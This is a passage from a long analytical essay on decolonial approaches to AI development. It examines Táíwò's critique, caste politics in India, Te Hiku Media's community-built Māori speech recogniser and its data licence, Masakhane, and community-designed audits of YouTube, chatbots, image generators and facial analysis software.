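Reviewers have also questioned Táíwò's choice of opponents. Nyamnjoh (2024), in a review essay also called *Against Decolonization*, thinks his real targets are the Latin American decoloniality school and its African follower Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni, whom Táíwò discusses mostly in his notes. Nyamnjoh accepts that some writers hold the view Táíwò attacks, but says it is only one version of intellectual decolonisation. Mohamed and colleagues draw on the decoloniality school for the idea of coloniality and a preference for many kinds of knowledge over a single universal kind, so they can't dismiss Táíwò as irrelevant, even though their practical proposals are milder than its theory.

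Hull finds the best alternative in the work of Kwasi Wiredu, a Ghanaian philosopher whom Táíwò discusses at length. Wiredu proposed to review theories that colonial rule had shaped, compare them with the ideas they displaced, and choose between them on independent grounds. For example, he favoured an updated form of precolonial government by consensus over majority rule because he thought only consensus respects everyone's right to be represented in decisions, not because it was African. A developer could treat a prediction target the same way, by asking where it came from and which alternatives it displaced, then keeping or replacing it according to how well it serves the people concerned.

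### Caste and the trouble with local tradition

Táíwò's history also gives developers who want to learn from communities a reason for caution. Colonial governments in Africa often ruled through chiefs they had picked for obedience, and enforced "traditional" laws that were obsolete or newly invented. Táíwò calls this freezing of custom "sociocryonics". A team that asks a chief to speak for a district may therefore be consulting an office that colonial officials reshaped.

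In India, caste is older than colonial rule. Singh and colleagues trace it to ancient Hindu texts and to the dominance of Brahmins, the highest group in the hierarchy. British surveys later helped turn caste into administrative categories for the whole country. Singh and colleagues conclude that people taking a purely decolonial approach could restore a Brahmin view of society while believing they were restoring an Indian one. They report that Brahminical groups already use decolonial arguments to advance the Brahmin view, notably in debates about law.

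They draw on Kumar's *Indigeneity, caste, tribe and the limitations of decolonial thought* (2025), which uses oral accounts by Adivasis, members of India's Indigenous communities, to argue that the division of people into castes and tribes owes more to Brahminical ideas than to colonial ones. Scholars who look only for British influence will therefore miss much of what they want to undo.

Singh and colleagues discuss an image-generation model that other researchers had adapted to show non-Western cultures with more accurate local detail. They accept that this makes the pictures more inclusive from a decolonial point of view, but ask why the name of an Indian city should automatically produce a Hindu temple in the background. Representing India this way leaves out many Indians. This is also a difficulty for Birhane and Talat's solution, because the people who fill in a model's missing detail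 may be the ones with the most power locally.

The objection is well founded as a warning. The example shows how someone could use decolonial language to defend a casteist AI system, but it doesn't show that anyone has done so yet.

Singh and colleagues recommend keeping decolonial work and combining it with anti-caste approaches, including oral histories and local land-revenue records, which they say the colonial surveys did not influence. Other scholars also keep the word "decolonial". Menon (2022), in *Debunking Hindutva appropriation of decolonial thought*, treats its use by Hindu nationalists as an appropriation. Geetha (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge, Unthinking the Brahminical*, proposes a "Dalit decolonial feminist standpoint" (Dalits are the people the caste system treated as untouchable). This is a fair defence of the theory, but a developer still needs to find out which Indians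 a project has consulted and what the others would say.

Mohamed and colleagues anticipated some of this in 2020. Besides warning against dividing the world into "West and the rest", they listed sweeping historical narratives of injustice and "speaking for the oppressed" among the pitfalls of decolonial theory. They recommended balancing it with economic analysis, psychology, and historical and literary criticism. Wider reading would help a team notice that "the community" includes landlords and servants. The team would still have to decide whom to believe when the two groups disagree, and could still present its own preference as theirs.

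### What survives without the word

If developers stopped saying "decolonial", most of the practical proposals would lose very little.

| Proposal | Reason that needs no colonial history | What the history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Report errors separately for each group | An average can hide a small group | Which groups to check |
| Check who gains from a target | An accurate prediction can serve the wrong aim | Which alternatives earlier rulers pushed aside |
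| Raise labellers' pay and shorten their shifts | The work is harmful and badly paid | A possible claim to a share of profits |
| Distrust records about closely watched families | Uneven scrutiny distorts the data | The likely direction of the error |
| Let affected people contest or stop a system | They bear the cost of its mistakes | Reasons to doubt official spokesmen |
| Return Indigenous land | Very little | The claim itself |

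Developers can stop using the word "decolonial" and still take colonial history into account. Táíwò himself accepts colonial explanations when someone specifies how colonialism produced the result and why that explanation is better than the alternatives. The New Zealand case meets this standard reasonably well, and a developer could include the explanation in a project plan without calling the plan decolonial.

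Claims for repair are different, because they depend on who took what from whom. Ali's call for reparations and Tuck and Yang's demand for land make no sense without that history. A labeller in Nairobi can ask for safer work simply because the work is harming her. But if she asks for part of the company's profits as compensation for colonial rule, she needs an argument that connects that rule to her wages and the company's gains.

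## Data and models built under community control

Muldoon and Wu put most hope in projects that marginalised groups lead themselves. The community decides what to build, gathers the data, sets the terms for others to use it, and trains the model or commissions someone else to. This goes further than reverse tutelage, in which a company learns from outsiders but keeps the final decision. The best-documented example is a speech recogniser (a program that turns speech into text) that a Māori radio station in northern New Zealand built for its own language. The station has published its mistakes as well as its results, so outsiders can see fairly precisely what community control changed.

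### From a radio archive to a speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media has broadcast from Kaitāia since 1990 and belongs collectively to five tribes of the Far North. Its main purpose is to revive te reo Māori, the Māori language. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues report in *Fit for our purpose, not yours* that the language has about 71,000 highly proficient speakers, after repeated attempts since the late nineteenth century to replace it with English.

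The project began years before anyone at the station considered AI. According to the station's own account, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), elders and other native speakers met in May 2013 and decided to digitise the archive. They wanted their stories online instead of on cassettes in boxes. The big global platforms required users to sign over certain rights, so the station built its own platform, Whare Kōrero ("house of speech"). By 2017 the station had digitised thousands of hours of recordings, but transcribing them by hand was very slow.

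To train a speech recogniser, the station needed recordings with matching text. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* describes how staff first explained the aim to elders and asked them to come in and read phrases aloud. That produced too little speech, so the station ran a public campaign. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of speech. Few companies could have collected so much so quickly from speakers of a small language, and the station attributes its success partly to the trust it had built as a broadcaster.

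The first model learned from nearly 400 hours of speech. Later versions used about 5,000 hours and could also handle English and sentences that mix the two languages. One person transcribes each archive recording, and a senior language expert reviews the transcript. If the audio is unclear, the two discuss what the speaker probably said.

### Word error rate, and a dialect that disappeared

The standard score for a speech recogniser is its word error rate:

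word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

The reference is a correct transcript. If someone says "the old boat leaves at noon" and the program writes "the gold boat leaves noon", it has substituted one word and deleted another, so its error rate is 2/6, or 33 per cent.

Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that the Māori recogniser's error rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent as the station improved it. NVIDIA reports 92 per cent accuracy for Māori and 82 per cent for bilingual speech. These are good results for a language with so little data, but they come from the station and one of its suppliers.

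Leoni and colleagues also describe a model that the station refused to release even though it scored better than the existing one. The existing model tended to lose text when a second person started speaking. The team made an hour of test material from radio news segments, then joined recordings of different speakers to create more training examples. The new model handled changes of speaker better and had a lower word error rate.

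The language specialists then read the new model's transcripts. Many native speakers in the region pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier models had spelled such words correctly, but the new one sometimes wrote *whakamua* (forward) as *haka mua*, which Leoni and colleagues call gibberish. It had also begun to confuse *ko* and *kua*, two words that can mark tense.

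Word error rate barely distinguishes these faults. Writing *haka mua* counts as two errors, a substitution and an insertion, and writing *ko* for *kua* counts as one. Suppose a model makes 120 errors in 1,000 words, and a new version removes 50 of them but adds 10 by splitting dialect words. The error rate falls from 12 to 8 per cent, but northern speakers get nonsense. The specialists decided to tolerate the *ko* and *kua* problem for a while, because either word could be grammatical. They would not accept split dialect words in a tool for people who speak that dialect.

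The engineers suspected that 930 extra hours of English had strengthened the link between the sound "h" and the letter "h". They added about 90 hours of speech with plenty of regional variation and more than 500 hours of synthetic mixed-language data. This fixed the dialect problem well enough for release, and the overall error rate fell again. The team added both kinds of data together, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

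This is stronger evidence than most projects in this tradition can offer, because it connects a decision to a change in the finished system. Māori linguists at a company might well notice the same fault, but here two or three language specialists in Kaitāia could delay a release, and their organisation was accountable to the speakers.

### Two tests of te reo Māori

Te Hiku also wrote its own test, Te Taumata, because it thought FLEURS, a widely used multilingual test, was poor. FLEURS consists of recordings of people reading Wikipedia sentences that translators put into each language. Duncan and colleagues assessed the Māori part as they would a student's work. The translator had described heavy traffic with *taumaha*, which means physically or emotionally heavy, and two of the four readers had poor pronunciation.

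| | Te Taumata | FLEURS (Māori) |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |
| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |
| Source | Interviews, broadcasts and community meetings | Translated Wikipedia sentences, read aloud |

The most important part of Te Taumata uses speech from four native speakers born before 1930, who learned the language at home with little influence from English. The station wants learners to hear and imitate that kind of speech. As the recogniser improved on these speakers, it got slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and on bilingual speech. Duncan and colleagues accept the loss, although they expect younger speakers and learners to use the technology most. A company trying to please the most users would probably have made the opposite choice.

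The recogniser also got worse on FLEURS while it improved on the older speakers. Someone who looked only at FLEURS would have concluded that the project was making the recogniser worse.

Te Taumata favours the station's model because its recordings come from the same archive as much of the training data, and Duncan and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards the northern dialect. They keep the test private to protect the community's control over it, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the scores. They could reduce this problem by letting an independent Māori body from another region run the test without taking a copy.

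The private test makes it difficult to compare the recogniser with general models. ElevenLabs, which sells a transcription model called Scribe, publishes error rates for Māori on FLEURS of 15.6 per cent for Scribe v1, 36.5 for OpenAI's Whisper Large v3, 42.3 for Google's Gemini Flash 2 and 99.9 for Deepgram's Nova 2, which evidently couldn't transcribe Māori at all. The 10 per cent error rate comes from Te Taumata, so the gap between it and these figures doesn't measure the benefit of community control. The vendors' models are also old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may do much better.

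### Would more data have been enough?

Between the 27 per cent model and the 10 per cent model, the station increased its training data more than twelvefold. It also switched from Mozilla's DeepSpeech to the Conformer, a newer type of network that it took from NVIDIA's software. Either change, or more careful transcription, could account for much of the improvement.

A speech model's accuracy does not depend only on how much data it was trained on. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of te reo Māori. That is more than three times what Te Hiku had for its first model, yet Whisper Large v3 gets over a third of Māori words wrong on FLEURS. Much of the 1,381 hours may not be usable Māori, though, since OpenAI found that most of its supposed Welsh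 translation data was English audio that software had misidentified.

The dialect problem is a better argument against judging training data by its hours. If the engineers were right, 930 hours of English did damage that a much smaller amount of well-chosen Māori speech helped to repair. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a similar result in speech synthesis, the conversion of text to spoken audio. Keegan and Eng reached an error rate of 6.78 per cent with under eight hours of good recordings, although developers usually recommend hundreds. Imitating one clear voice is easier than understanding everyone who might speak, so that result is weak evidence of how much data a speech recogniser needs.

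Te Hiku fine-tuned OpenAI's Whisper, training the finished model further on data in its care. According to the summary in Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, errors fell significantly, but Te Hiku said it still wouldn't use such a model in production, for ethical reasons. The improvement suggests that good Māori data raise accuracy whoever designed the model. If OpenAI had the same recordings and transcripts, it could presumably get much of the same benefit.

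Community control helped the station obtain recordings, transcribe them accurately and notice faults that the score didn't reflect, but it probably doesn't make a network more accurate on its own. A fair test of how much it matters would train the same design on equal amounts of scraped and community-checked Māori speech, then have speakers from several regions judge the results.

### Guardianship in place of ownership

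Te Hiku describes its role as *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, with duties to the people on the tapes, their ancestors and their descendants. It does not claim to own the recordings. Its Kaitiakitanga licence sets terms of use based on this idea. Kukutai (2024) reports that the licence for the programming interface, which lets other software use the station's models, forbids surveillance, tracking and building collections of Māori text or speech. The terms for Kaituhi, the transcription service, prohibit using it to build Māori datasets or language models. People who contribute recordings through the station's pronunciation app let Te Hiku use them to improve its own models, and Te Hiku promises to use the data only for purposes that fit the licence's values and help the language.

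By contrast, an ordinary open-source licence lets anyone reuse the work for almost any purpose. The station argues that openness favours whoever has the most computers and engineers. A small tribe and a large technology company may both have the right to download a dataset, but only the company can train a large model on it.

The CARE principles make a similar argument about Indigenous data in general. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published them in 2019 as a complement to the FAIR principles, which ask researchers to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE stands for:

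- **Collective benefit:** the people the data come from should gain from their use.
- **Authority to control:** those people should govern the data and have a say in who uses them.
- **Responsibility:** users should show how their work supports the community, including its skills and its language.
- **Ethics:** users should weigh harms and benefits from the community's point of view, including those from future uses.

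A dataset can satisfy both FAIR and CARE, because FAIR allows conditions on access, but it can't easily satisfy CARE if its licence lets anyone use it for any purpose. If a university puts recordings of elders online with good documentation, it may have done all that open-data rules require. Under CARE, it would also have to find out whether the elders' community wants the recordings online, and what the community would get if a company built a product from them.

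In a 2024 agreement, RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, let Te Hiku train its tools on old broadcasts after the national sound archive had consulted Māori individuals and tribes. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) lists the conditions. Te Hiku may not make money from its access to the recordings or use them outside the agreement, and it receives only material that RNZ has already broadcast. A review must check whether the tools handle dialects better and transcribe old names correctly. The review requirement is unusual and sensible, because it ties permission to how well the tools work for the people whose speech they use.

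Some Māori are more sceptical of talk of sovereignty. Taiuru, a Māori writer on data and technology, argues that Māori are perhaps the worst offenders in commercialising the language. He points to an online dictionary that charges its users, and to people who created Māori terms for phones and printers and didn't share them. He complains that nobody speaks out until a Māori-owned business is under threat. The Māori data charter that *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* cites supports Māori digital businesses, so charging money does not in itself breach it. But his criticism raises a practical problem with the licence, which would stop another Māori group from using Kaituhi to prepare data for a rival recogniser, even if the group's speakers were keen.

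### Masakhane and African languages

Masakhane, a grassroots network of researchers across Africa, took a more open approach. Its best-known early project was on machine translation, and the 2020 paper about it, *Participatory Research for Low-Resourced Machine Translation*, has nearly fifty authors. Translators, programmers, people who collected texts and people who judged the results all took part, and some had no formal training in the field.

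They produced translation datasets, and models with test scores for more than 30 African languages, including Yorùbá, Igbo and isiZulu. They used standard network designs and scored the output with BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words in a machine translation also appear in a human one. BLEU can penalise a good translation that uses different words, so people also evaluated the output for about a third of the languages.

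Masakhane's main achievement was to widen the range of languages and researchers, but it had less control over its data. Much of the training text came from JW300, a collection of translated Jehovah's Witness publications, which its host later withdrew over copyright. A model trained mostly on religious magazines will also handle religious language better than everyday subjects such as market prices. The network released its work openly, so a company could use it without paying the volunteers or asking their permission.

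*Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues, 2026) describes more recent work on speech. UGSpeechData contains about 5,000 hours of checked recordings in five Ghanaian languages (Akan, Ewe, Dagbani, Dagaare and Ikposo). Separate groups recorded, validated and transcribed the speech. In another study, researchers tested seven Akan speech recognisers on picture descriptions, casual conversation, scripture readings and talk about money. Accuracy fell when the test speech differed from the kind a model was trained on.

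Neither project shows whether a community's model would beat a current general model on the same African recordings. The evidence that people in Africa find general models a poor fit is better. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Of the 385 whose answers they could classify, 51.9 per cent reported cultural or linguistic problems, such as a system that misunderstood their accent or assumed Western social norms. This shows that such problems are common among people who already use AI, but the survey would have missed those who gave up on it. It also relied on users' own reports, with no comparison group in Europe or North America, so it doesn't show how much worse African users fare.

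### A framework for decolonising speech recognition

Cunningham and colleagues argue that choices about data, scores and supported languages amount to a "linguistic policy", even when nobody has written one down. A menu that offers French but not Wolof pushes Senegalese users towards French. The choice of score can also be a policy. Yorùbá distinguishes some words only by tone, so a speech recogniser that gets the consonants and vowels right may still produce the wrong word. Cunningham and colleagues therefore recommend measuring tone errors separately.

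They sort failures into three kinds: misrecognition, where the transcript is wrong; misalignment, where the words are right but the system misses what the speaker meant; and mistrust, where people stop using a system because it seems unreliable or intrusive. Their example of misalignment is a phrase in Twi, a Ghanaian language, that can express admiration but sounds like an insult when translated literally. If the recogniser transcribed that phrase correctly, the team should repair the translator. The categories are useful for finding harm, but developers would still need to trace each failure to the component that caused it.

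In their design process, communities write the labelling rules, keep the right to withdraw their data, help decide where a system runs, and report faults that its owner must fix. They can also decide that a machine should not recognise certain speech, for instance because of cultural protocol or fear of surveillance.

Cunningham and colleagues have not tested their framework. They present it as a conceptual and methodological contribution and propose three follow-up studies, including one on whether community-written prompts and local labelling rules change accuracy and trust. Te Hiku exercised the kind of authority they recommend when it refused to release a model that mangled its dialect, but the station did this before the framework existed.

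### What stayed the same

Te Hiku changed the data, the test, the terms of use and the people who approve a release, but it didn't invent a new kind of machine learning. Its recogniser uses a published network design and standard training software, and the team still calculates word error rate before the specialists look at the transcripts. The model has 120 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, compared with 1,550 million for the large versions of Whisper. It is smaller mainly because it covers two languages, and it takes less computing power to train and run.

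The recogniser struggled to write long numbers as numerals. Leoni and colleagues suggest that this was partly because such numbers were rare in the data and some had stray spaces after the commas. A common technique they borrowed for breaking text into pieces may have made the problem worse. Even so, they could fix most of their problems by changing the data. This would disappoint a developer who believes that machine learning itself is colonial, but it is encouraging for a community that wants a working tool soon.

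There is less evidence about the effect on people. About 20 Māori radio stations use Whare Kōrero, and RNZ planned to use the station's models in its own work. Faster transcription makes old recordings easier to search, which surely helps learners and families. None of these reports measures whether anyone speaks more Māori as a result.

### Scraping, money and computers

A licence binds only the people who accept it. A company that takes recordings from elsewhere on the web never sees the licence's terms, and may not know or care who the speakers are. In *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) object to the use of 1,381 hours of recordings to train Whisper. Willison (2023) quotes them asking where such projects got Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to build something from it and release the result.

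Ordinary copyright is a poor answer to these questions. It usually protects a recording or text for whoever holds the rights, whereas Te Hiku is concerned with a language that belongs to a whole people. Withdrawing data is also difficult once a model has been trained. In *Māori language governance & removal*, posted on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, mmitchell proposed that OpenAI retrain Whisper without Māori data. Someone replied that this version handled only English and pointed to the multilingual one. Even if OpenAI had agreed, people who had already downloaded the original model could have kept using it.

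The station has avoided renting computers for training. Keoni Mahelona, its technology chief, says it runs eight NVIDIA processors in a "derelict, rundown, musky-smelling building". This keeps the recordings out of other people's data centres, but the station still depends on an American company for its chips and much of its software. Training a large general model would take far more equipment, which most communities that wanted one would have to rent. Small tasks may be cheaper, since the software for the Māori synthetic voice can run offline on a local machine.

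Money may be a bigger threat to the station's independence than hardware. The New Zealand government's seven-year grant for Papa Reo, the station's language technology project, began in 2020 and is close to its end. In 2026, the national network of Māori radio stations considered going to court over a possible loss of government funding, according to The Spinoff's *New details emerge of Te Māngai Pāho's vision for Māori news*. The network's chair, Peter-Lucas Jones, is also Te Hiku's chief executive. Māori broadcasting as a whole then received extra money in the budget. A community can control its data and still rely on a government to pay the people who look after that data, and in this case the government is the successor to the one that colonised the community.

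### Participation-washing

Critics use the term participation-washing for projects in which an organisation invites people to take part, gives them little power, and then presents their involvement as proof that the system is legitimate. Mona Sloane and others made this charge in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* and argued that organisations should recognise participation as work. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a few representatives may end up speaking for everyone, and that a project may collect people's data without sharing the benefits or letting them withdraw.

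One reply is to treat participation as a form of government, with rights that people can enforce. Te Hiku comes fairly close to this, because the tribes own the organisation and its language specialists can stop a release. People who gave seven minutes of speech to their own radio station also knew better what they were supporting than someone whose voice a company scraped from the web. Who should be paid is still an open question. It seems fair to ask for a few minutes of speech as a gift, but months of transcription is a job, and relying on volunteers for it will favour people who can afford to work unpaid.

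Community ownership doesn't ensure that all members count equally. Te Hiku answers to five northern tribes, though its tools serve Māori speakers everywhere, and it prioritises the speech of elders over that of young people. The station states these choices openly and has since sought more regional variety, which is a reasonable response, but speakers from the South Island may still want a vote on its decisions.

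Another reply is that limited participation can be worth having. Jones complained to the NZ Herald (2024) that no proficient Māori speakers were involved in creating the big companies' AI tools. *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* (Tukaki, 2026) reports that Google has since worked with Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the Māori Language Commission, to improve how Google Maps pronounces place names. Many more people will hear those names than will ever use Kaituhi. Google still owns the product, so whether this is participation-washing depends on how much say the commission had, above all on whether it could have delayed the release if the names still sounded wrong.

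## Audits designed with the people affected

Anyone can test what YouTube or ChatGPT does, even though few people can train a replacement. An audit is a structured test of a system's behaviour, often by people outside the team that built it. Auditors usually can't see the code, so they choose inputs and record the outputs. For example, they might send recruiting software the same CV under different names.

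Auditors have to decide beforehand which differences to look for. Most audits have taken place in the United States or Western Europe, and those that test for racial bias usually rely on American categories. In an audit designed with the people affected, researchers first ask them what harm they have noticed, then use the answers to write test queries and decide what to count. They then sample the system's behaviour and use the results to press for change.

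### Kyrgyz children and Russian videos

*Empire Amplifier* describes such an audit in Kyrgyzstan, which belonged to the Russian Empire and later to the Soviet Union until 1991. Before the audit, members of the team had spent about eight months with 15 Kyrgyz families in Bishkek, the capital. Many of the children answered in Russian when adults spoke to them in Kyrgyz, and 70 of the 74 videos researchers saw them watch were in Russian. Parents blamed YouTube but didn't know how to change its recommendations. After one family blocked popular Russian bloggers, the children watched almost everything in English.

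The families wanted to know whether YouTube was steering their children towards Russian, and what they could do about it. The research questions came from conversations among the families, Kyrgyz research assistants, and the American and Kyrgyz authors.

The team tested only YouTube, using "sock puppets", programs that imitate a person using a web browser, to avoid monitoring real children. The programs ran on computers in Kyrgyzstan, with Kyrgyz as the preferred language, and collected 10,741 different videos.

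The team measured colonial content by counting videos in Russian. No publicly available model could transcribe spoken Kyrgyz, so two students from a Bishkek university independently marked each video as containing Kyrgyz, Russian, English, another language or no language, and a third settled disagreements. The students earned about $10.80 an hour, compared with less than $2 for the Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI.

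A Kyrgyz creator may post in Russian, so the students also recorded the apparent ethnicity of the people on screen. Only 2.7 per cent of the 4,424 Russian-language videos showed anyone they thought looked Kyrgyz, so few of these videos seem to have been made locally, though this method would miss animations by Kyrgyz creators.

### What the simulated children saw

| Test | What the programs did | Main result |
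|---|---|---|
| New user | Opened the homepage 232 times in Bishkek and 232 times in Kochkor, a Kyrgyz-speaking village | Roughly equal amounts of Russian and Kyrgyz in both places |
| Search | Entered 144 popular search terms as people had typed them, then in Russian and in Kyrgyz | More Russian and much less Kyrgyz for children's topics than for adults' |
| Browsing | Watched ten Kyrgyz children's videos, then browsed at random for eight steps | Kyrgyz led at first, but English and wordless videos overtook it |
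| Shared device | Watched ten Kyrgyz videos for adults, then ten for children, then browsed | Kyrgyz stayed ahead of Russian and English throughout |

The homepage result is striking for Kochkor, where hardly anyone is a native Russian speaker. In the search test, Kyrgyz words returned more videos in Kyrgyz than in any other language. But 71 per cent of the children's original search terms were in Russian, and some terms, such as "TikTok" and "Harry Potter", look the same in both languages. For these shared terms, the odds of a Russian result were 4.81 times the odds of a Kyrgyz one. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 15 per cent of the results were in Kyrgyz, about 46 per cent would be in Russian.

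Browsing led simulated children away from Kyrgyz even when they had watched only Kyrgyz videos. Simulated adults who had watched Kyrgyz videos weren't led away from Kyrgyz, nor were simulated children who had watched Russian videos led away from Russian. The parents were therefore right that YouTube does little to keep a child watching in Kyrgyz. The search results support the charge of Russian influence better than the browsing test does, because the videos that overtook Kyrgyz ones by the last step of browsing were in English or had no words.

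A shortage of Kyrgyz children's videos can't fully explain the outcome, since two channels alone offered more than 1,300 hours. The far larger audience for Russian cartoons might explain it. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism, but argue that explaining the outcome wouldn't justify it. The audit also measured recommendations but didn't measure children's speech. Children in Bishkek quote Russian videos, but some middle-class parents also speak mostly Russian to them.

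The result about shared devices is the most useful for families. The researchers advise parents to share a phone with their children instead of buying them their own, to translate a child's request into Kyrgyz before searching, and to exchange playlists. Parents can do all of this without YouTube's cooperation. However, the team tested sharing only with programs that click at random, unlike real children, who also may not want to share. The researchers also propose that YouTube let users filter recommendations by language. *Empire Amplifier* reports no response from the company, so there is no evidence yet that the audit changed the system.

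The team also tried to repeat the audit in Haiti, Algeria and Ukraine. In Algeria, it expected YouTube to recommend French videos, but YouTube mostly recommended recitations from the Quran. From a count of French videos alone, the researchers might have concluded that YouTube wasn't amplifying colonial content. They didn't, because they didn't know what Algerian families were worried about. This is a good argument for talking to people first, since the researchers couldn't interpret the measure in Algeria as they had in Bishkek.

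### A maths problem about pineapples

For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) asked teachers to design auditing tools. In March 2025 they held four one-hour workshops with 22 public school educators on Oʻahu. Public schools in Hawaiʻi have to teach Hawaiian language and culture, and about 40 per cent of the participants had used AI for tasks involving these subjects.

The researchers showed the teachers real chatbot outputs, including a maths puzzle for ten-year-olds in Honolulu. In the puzzle, Malia picks four more pineapples than Leilani, who picks twice as many as Kai, and together they pick 28. A standard accuracy test would find that Kai has to pick 4.8 pineapples. Most of the teachers objected because pineapples recall the plantations of Hawaiʻi's colonisation, a problem the test would miss. They would have preferred something from their students' lives, such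 as taro.

Teachers described five kinds of misrepresentation:

- **Errors:** a chatbot mixed up two traditional stories about Māui.
- **Superficial culture:** pictures of Hawaiʻi always contained hula skirts.
- **Western narratives:** histories took the American government's side and left out Queen Liliʻuokalani's.
- **Missing diversity:** a picture of a classroom showed only Polynesian children, though one teacher estimated that 30 per cent of the students at their school were white.
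- **A culture stuck in the past:** a "modern" classroom looked like one from the 1980s.

A bias test that counted Hawaiian faces would probably have given the classroom picture a good score.

Hawaiian stories and proverbs can have several legitimate versions, whereas ordinary fact-checking compares an answer with a single correct one. One group designed a tool that would show who wrote a source and who had taught the author. One participant said they wouldn't trust a source without knowing the author's teacher. Other groups wanted to show which perspectives an answer included and to let students flag bias themselves.

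The tool for tracing teachers would need records that may not exist online, and people to decide which sources are valid. Workshop participants disagreed about who those people should be. Those in one workshop favoured state education officials, those in another wanted no government involvement, and those in a third preferred to leave it to each school. Some participants also saw nothing wrong with the pineapples. Zhao and colleagues suggest sending doubtful cases to more experienced community members, which is sensible but gives those members a lot of power. The researchers have sketched the tool as a browser extension, and still need to find out whether it would help teachers catch more errors.

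### Caste in pictures of two people

Singh and colleagues warn that decolonial arguments can serve upper-caste interests. They drew on their own lives instead of recruiting participants, and four of the six grew up in India or Bangladesh. At family gatherings, one of them sat with everyone else, while another often had to sit in a place set aside for their caste.

They chose 16 Indian names. Some had upper-caste surnames, some had lower-caste surnames, some had surnames found in both groups, and some had no surname. In December 2025 they asked Google's Gemini to draw these people in six everyday settings, such as eating, working and praying. For each setting they requested one picture of each person and two of every possible pair:

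6 × (16 + 2 × 120) = 1,536 pictures

Earlier tests, which compared upper-caste with lower-caste names or labels, would have caught the contrast between an upper-caste woman smiling on a clean street and a lower-caste person sweeping a dirty one. But they would have missed how Gemini arranged people in relation to each other. In one picture of two people eating, the upper-caste woman sat in a clean home and the lower-caste person in a village shack, whereas an upper-caste Hindu and an upper-caste Muslim shared a table. In some pictures of worship that included a lower-caste name, a small village or street shrine replaced the temple. Hindu gods also appeared in the background of homes, schools and workplaces when nobody had asked for them.

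These pictures show a kind of harm that a score for each name would miss, but Singh and colleagues interpret selected examples and don't report how often each pattern occurred. They also requested each pair only once per prompt. Image generators produce a different picture every time, so any single contrast could be due to chance. A follow-up could generate each pair 50 times and ask viewers who haven't been told the names to count how often the two people share a table.

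### A week with an emotion classifier

In *Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing*, Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues (2024) had people test an emotion classifier on themselves. Such classifiers guess people's feelings from their faces, and some employers and schools use them. For about a week, 22 people in the United States photographed themselves at various moments and wrote down how they felt. They saw the labels from Morphcast, a commercial classifier, only after this, then rated the labels' accuracy from 1 to 5 and took part in interviews.

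The study applies a principle of reflective design, that technology should help its users doubt how it works. The researchers asked for people's own accounts first and used them as the standard for judging the software. Several participants then questioned the idea behind the software. One said that a face shows a sudden reaction but not a lasting mood. Another pointed out that a student who looks unhappy in class may be upset about something outside school. A test of accuracy alone would miss that problem, because the software could read the emotion correctly and the school could still wrongly blame the lesson.

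Participants also suggested reasons for errors, including dim light, glasses and too little training data on Indian men with beards. They didn't always agree, and one found that sunglasses made no difference. A larger audit could test these explanations, for example by photographing the same people with and without glasses in the same light.

Howell and colleagues set out to encourage reflection and only later saw the study as an informal audit. They expected many mismatches and told participants about the technology's risks beforehand, so the participants' criticism isn't surprising. A sample of 22 volunteers is also too small to compare error rates between groups reliably.

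### Facial analysis before and after public criticism

The best evidence that an audit can change products comes from *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of members of parliament and reported errors separately for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women and men. They sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and named the companies publicly two months later.

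*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit hadn't covered. The gap in this table is the highest error rate among the four groups minus the lowest, in percentage points.

| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
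| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 8.7% | Not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 6.6% | Not measured | 22.5 |

Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points across the three audited companies' systems. The systems also became more accurate overall, so the companies narrowed the gap between groups without sacrificing average performance.

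IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their updates, so public criticism probably contributed. But nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. The auditors also didn't choose the companies at random. IBM released its new version only 66 days after receiving the results, so the problem may have been easy to fix, or an update may already have been under way.

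The size of the improvement also depends on the method of measurement. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 per cent. IBM counted only the cases where its software was more than 99 per cent confident.

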